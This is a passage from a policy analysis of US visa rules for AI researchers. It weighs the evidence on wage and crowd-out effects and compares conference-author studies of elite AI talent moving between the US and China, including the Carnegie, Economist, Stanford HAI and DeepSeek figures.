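The administration's arguments are mainly about jobs and pay. In *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, a department spokesperson calls OPT "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor" and says the fee would make foreign students "justify their worth to employers." Trump has said that companies use H-1Bs to "replace, rather than supplement, American workers." Critics also argue that foreign students take places in graduate schools that would otherwise go to Americans.

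*Immigration in High-Skill Labor Markets* (2006), by George Borjas of Harvard, provides some support for the argument about wages. Borjas compared fields and years with larger and smaller inflows of foreign doctoral students. He found that when immigration raised the number of PhDs in a field by 10 percent, the earnings of people who graduated at about the same time fell by 3 to 4 percent. About half of the fall came from more graduates taking low-paid postdoctoral posts. That part of the effect is probably smaller in AI, where most PhDs go straight to companies.

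*Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.* (Bound, Khanna and Morales, 2017) models the US economy from 1994 to 2001 with and without the immigration of those years. In the model without it, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent more in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. The model also shows Americans as a whole gaining from immigration, through cheaper technology and higher output, although the workers who compete most closely with immigrants lose.

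The evidence that foreigners take Americans' places at university is weaker. In an earlier paper, *Do Foreign Students Crowd Out Native Students from Graduate Programs?* (2004), Borjas found little effect on the typical American student, though fewer white American men enrolled where foreign enrollment grew, especially at elite universities. Kevin Shih, in *Do International Students Crowd-Out or Cross-Subsidize Americans in Higher Education?* (2017), found that foreign graduate students increased American enrollment, apparently because their tuition helped pay for more places. Shih's result fits master's programs, which charge high tuition, better than PhD programs, which usually pay their students.

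National totals don't suggest that Americans and foreigners compete for a fixed number of STEM PhD places. Figures that Zwetsloot and colleagues took from the Survey of Earned Doctorates imply that the number of STEM PhDs rose by 54 percent among Americans and 52 percent among foreigners between 2000–2005 and 2012–2017. AI may be an exception. CSET reported in 2019 that the number of American graduate students in AI-related programs had not grown since 1990. Supporters of immigration restrictions can read this as evidence that foreign students crowded out Americans, and opponents as a sign that Americans with bachelor's degrees in computing could already get good jobs. The enrollment figures alone don't show which is right.

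Opponents of restriction also doubt that the jobs would go to Americans. Reuters reports that some of the largest users of H-1Bs, including Google's parent company Alphabet, are expanding in India as visas become harder to get. The effect on wages also depends on demand. In January 2025, CEA judged that demand for AI skills was growing faster than the supply from US colleges, but warned that its evidence was limited.

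The United States keeps much of the commercial benefit when foreign graduates take their American training abroad, but it benefits more when they stay. Shvadron and colleagues studied this using patent citations. American companies and institutions made about 70 percent of the world's patent citations to papers that scientists wrote before leaving the United States, and about 50 percent of the citations to papers they wrote afterward. The share from the scientists' new countries rose only from 2 percent to 10 percent.

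The complaint about cheap labor applies least to AI PhDs, whom employers compete for, and most to outsourcing firms that fill routine computing jobs. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports that H-1B registrations by large outsourcing firms have fallen by 92 percent. The wage-weighted lottery also puts these firms at a disadvantage and favors well-paid researchers. A flat OPT fee would not vary with salary, so it would weigh most heavily on graduates whose first jobs pay modestly, including those at universities and start-ups.

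## Tracking elite researchers, and competition with China

Stay rates count every graduate equally, although a few hundred people may matter more to competition between countries than thousands of others. Researchers track this smaller group using the author lists of the NeurIPS conference. They look up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works, then count how many ended up in a different country from where they started.

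### Counting conference authors

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, developed the method. In an early version covering the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) assigned authors to the country of their high school if it could identify the school, and otherwise to the country of their first degree. It published fuller editions for the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the first of which sampled 675 authors.

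In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment repeated the study for the 2025 conference. They sampled 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of the total, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). They took career histories from OpenReview, the site where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS, and processed them with AI tools and human checks, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

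| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 column comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the other two from Ma and Yang. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share in 2022 at 42 percent, not 46, which would make the fall since then 8 percentage points instead of 12.

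Ma and Yang included only authors with a complete career history, so their sample is not random. The Economist drew a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found 37 percent working for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. China's lead therefore doesn't depend on excluding authors with incomplete histories, but it may be slightly narrower than Carnegie's seven points.

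The choice of conference could still favor China. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company labs. Citations are a useful check because they depend on what other researchers find valuable. Stanford HAI found that US institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only 46 of the top 100 from 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. The trend is the same, but the United States was still slightly ahead in 2024.

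### Where researchers in the United States come from

In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie reports a rise of 4 points since then, which suggests about 42 percent in 2025. It also reports that 13 percent of all authors in its sample started in the United States, that 89 percent of those still work there, and that US-based researchers make up 34 percent of the sample. These figures imply that about 34 percent of US-based researchers have American first degrees, which leaves about a quarter who started in other countries. The Economist estimates about 35 percent each for China and the United States.

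Both studies therefore suggest that around two-thirds of elite researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad, compared with 69 percent in 2019. That is well above the 57 percent of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates who are foreign-born. The foreign-born share of elite researchers is probably even higher, because counting by first degree misses immigrants who took theirs in the United States.

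The wider AI workforce seems to be changing differently from the elite. *Talent in, Talent out*, a study by the European think tank interface using data from September 2025, found that the Chinese-trained share of AI workers was falling across major destination countries while the Indian-trained share was growing. Among elite researchers in the United States, the Chinese-trained share rose, and Carnegie found that a smaller share of India's elite researchers worked there than in 2022.

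Carnegie also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures roughly equal the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degree there, not the number who moved in 2025. In a sample of 10,280, for example, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent had taken their first degree there, a difference of about 2,160 people that built up over decades.

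Carnegie's ratio of 30 to 1 has the same limitation. It compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China, regardless of when they moved. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrongly presents Carnegie's ratio as a comparison of how many researchers moved in each direction. Some of the "US-origin" researchers in China are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America and returned home.

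### High retention with a falling share

For their December 2025 follow-up, Sheehan and Zhuang identified the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and were at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With a sample this small, the true retention rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 92 percent.

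A country can keep most of its researchers and still lose share if the field grows quickly elsewhere. Suppose 460 of 1,000 elite researchers are in the United States, and the total number of elite researchers doubles to 2,000 in three years. If the United States keeps 428 of its researchers and gains 250 of the 1,000 newcomers, its count rises 47 percent to 678, but its share falls from 46 percent to 34 percent.

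China's share of all authors has risen by 14 points since 2022, and two changes contributed about equally. The Chinese-origin share of authors rose from 46 to 57 percent, which would have added about 6 points if the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers working in China had not changed. Most of the remaining gain came from an increase in that proportion. The Economist found that three-fifths of Chinese-origin researchers now stay in China for graduate study.

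More Chinese researchers who study abroad are also returning. Among Chinese-origin authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 percent worked in China in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. Only ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up had returned, but the findings are compatible because The Economist's group includes people who studied outside the United States or graduated after 2019. Recent graduates may be leaving America at a higher rate than the established researchers in the follow-up, and its results would not show such a change.

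Chinese-origin researchers seem to account for only a small part of the drop in the US share. In the Carnegie and KrASIA figures, the share of all authors who were Chinese-origin researchers based in the United States fell from about 18 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2025, while the share who were other US-based researchers fell from about 29 percent to 20 percent. One reason is that Americans are a shrinking part of the field. The Economist found that the share of authors who began their studies in the United States fell from 20 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2025.

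### The 89 percent drop in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, including 80 percent in the last year. The 89 percent probably refers to net flow (arrivals minus departures), which is what the section on mobility measures, although the wording suggests a drop in arrivals.

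Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. In a hypothetical example, 400 people arrive and 164 leave, so the net flow is 236. If arrivals then fall 62 percent to 150 and departures fall to 124, the net flow falls 89 percent to 26. Stanford HAI finds that actual arrivals and departures have both declined.

The 12-month rolling average of the US net inflow of AI researchers and developers fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, the United States gained about 3,900 people a year at the peak and about 300 in 2025, or nearly 2 percent and about 0.1 percent of its roughly 220,000 such workers.

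The data come from Zeki, a company that compiles career histories from public sources. According to the appendix of the Stanford HAI report, Zeki's database covers 658,000 people in 21 countries who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. Zeki assigns each person to the country where they worked that year and counts a change of country as a move. People often update their profiles late, and until they do, Zeki assumes they haven't moved. This hides both recent arrivals and recent departures, which shrinks the difference between them, so part of the 80 percent drop in one year may disappear as people update their profiles.

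Other data suggest a milder slowdown. The consulting firm BCG, which tracks a much broader group of skilled workers, found that cross-border moves by AI specialists fell 12 percent worldwide in 2025 (BCG 2026). Its previous report, *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025), estimated that the United States had gained a net 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, about 7 percent of its total.

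Zeki does not cover China, so its data cannot contradict Carnegie's findings about Chinese researchers. An engineer who leaves Stanford for Tsinghua may not appear as a departure. The US drop probably has more to do with India than with China, since Stanford HAI describes the US and Indian trends as near mirror images. India's net loss had shrunk to 16.9 by 2025, on the same rolling average.

A low net flow in 2025 would be consistent with Carnegie's large net gain even if the flow data fully covered China, because Carnegie's figure is a stock rather than a flow. Together, the two sources suggest that the United States still employs a great many foreign researchers but is adding far fewer than in 2022.

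### Evidence from companies

The first 11 researchers Meta hired for its superintelligence lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Half of the lab's staff were from China, according to a leaked list. At OpenAI, The Economist found that only 15 percent of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, though the 483 included marketing and design staff.

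A team of 11 is too small to represent the industry, since replacing one person can change a share by nine points. The finding that 77 percent of top US AI companies had a first- or second-generation immigrant founder doesn't show what share of founders are immigrants. That share could be much lower, because a company with four founders counts if only one of them meets the definition.

A Hoover Institution (2026) study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, published jointly with Stanford HAI, covers the 356 researchers credited on the seven main papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271 of them. Of those, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had a US affiliation at some point, and most of those 80 are now in China.

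The share who never left China is good evidence that a company can build a leading model with a largely home-trained team. But across the seven papers, nearly half of the authors with known careers had some affiliation abroad, so Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China." That description may be true of the core contributors to one model, DeepSeek R1, none of whom had a foreign degree, according to The Economist.

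Johnston and Zegart also conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because most of the DeepSeek authors with American experience returned to China. Their sample cannot support this, since people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China whatever proportion of US-trained researchers returns. Measuring that proportion requires starting with everyone who was in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

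### Does recruitment weaken China?

Supporters of recruitment argue that a Chinese researcher who settles in the United States strengthens American AI and leaves China with one fewer expert. In November 2026 Ma argued in *The Washington Post* that American progress depends heavily on Chinese talent. He called for repealing an order from Trump's first term that limits the entry of Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. One of his examples is Kaiming He, who co-wrote one of the most influential papers in AI at a Microsoft lab in Beijing and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

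The United States clearly benefits if 35 to 42 percent of its elite researchers have first degrees from China. The harm to China from losing such researchers has shrunk. In 2019, 56 percent of Chinese-origin researchers at NeurIPS were at US institutions. The Carnegie and KrASIA figures imply that this share fell to about 38 percent in 2022 and 25 percent in 2025. China also has many more potential replacements, since it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States.

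### The risk of knowledge transfer

Critics of relying on Chinese nationals worry that they will pass American knowledge to China, either by stealing secrets or by taking their expertise home. Zegart and Johnston, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), make the second argument about DeepSeek, describing a one-way transfer of knowledge. In The Star's report, Sheehan argues that the benefits of hiring and working with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage.

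Conference data record where people work, not what they disclose, so they cannot settle the dispute over espionage. They are more informative about expertise, but a count of returnees understates what China gains from them. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to China, though several became influential there. Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI, whose models many American start-ups now use.

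Excluding Chinese researchers would prevent some of these losses, but the United States would also lose the much larger number who stay. Exclusion would also do little to protect research that appears at NeurIPS, which anyone can read. The sensitive knowledge is mostly in unpublished work at companies, which can restrict access to it without refusing to hire people from one country.

Suspicion of Chinese researchers can drive them away. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China. If such treatment persuades trained researchers to go home, it causes the transfer that officials want to prevent. China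 is also concerned about what people take abroad, and since September 15, 2026, it has restricted foreign travel by people who violate its export controls, according to The News International.

### Does US visa policy still matter?

China may now train so many researchers that American visa rules make little difference to its progress. In *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, Hsiao (2026) summarizes Johnston and Zegart's argument that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap with China. The conference data support this, since 69 percent of a larger group already work in China. Keeping Chinese students out of American universities would therefore deprive China of less than it would have in 2019, and could even help China by keeping more of them there.

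Visa rules matter much more to the United States than to China. The United States gets about two-thirds of its elite researchers from universities abroad, while China recruits almost entirely from its own graduates. Carnegie's figures imply that about 39 percent of all authors were Chinese-origin researchers working in China, and only about 2 percent were people from elsewhere working there. To attract more foreigners, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

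Looser visa rules might not bring back as many Chinese researchers as supporters hope. Carnegie attributes the rise in the number who stay in China to both better jobs there and tighter US restrictions, but its data cannot separate the two effects. Ma says pay at leading Chinese AI companies is "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its elite researchers even though the US order on Chinese graduate students does not apply to Koreans, so opportunities at home can evidently be enough to keep researchers there.

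The Economist calculates that elite researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. But having more researchers does not necessarily lead to better AI systems. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, although China already had more elite researchers that year. American developers also have much better access to the advanced chips needed to train such models.
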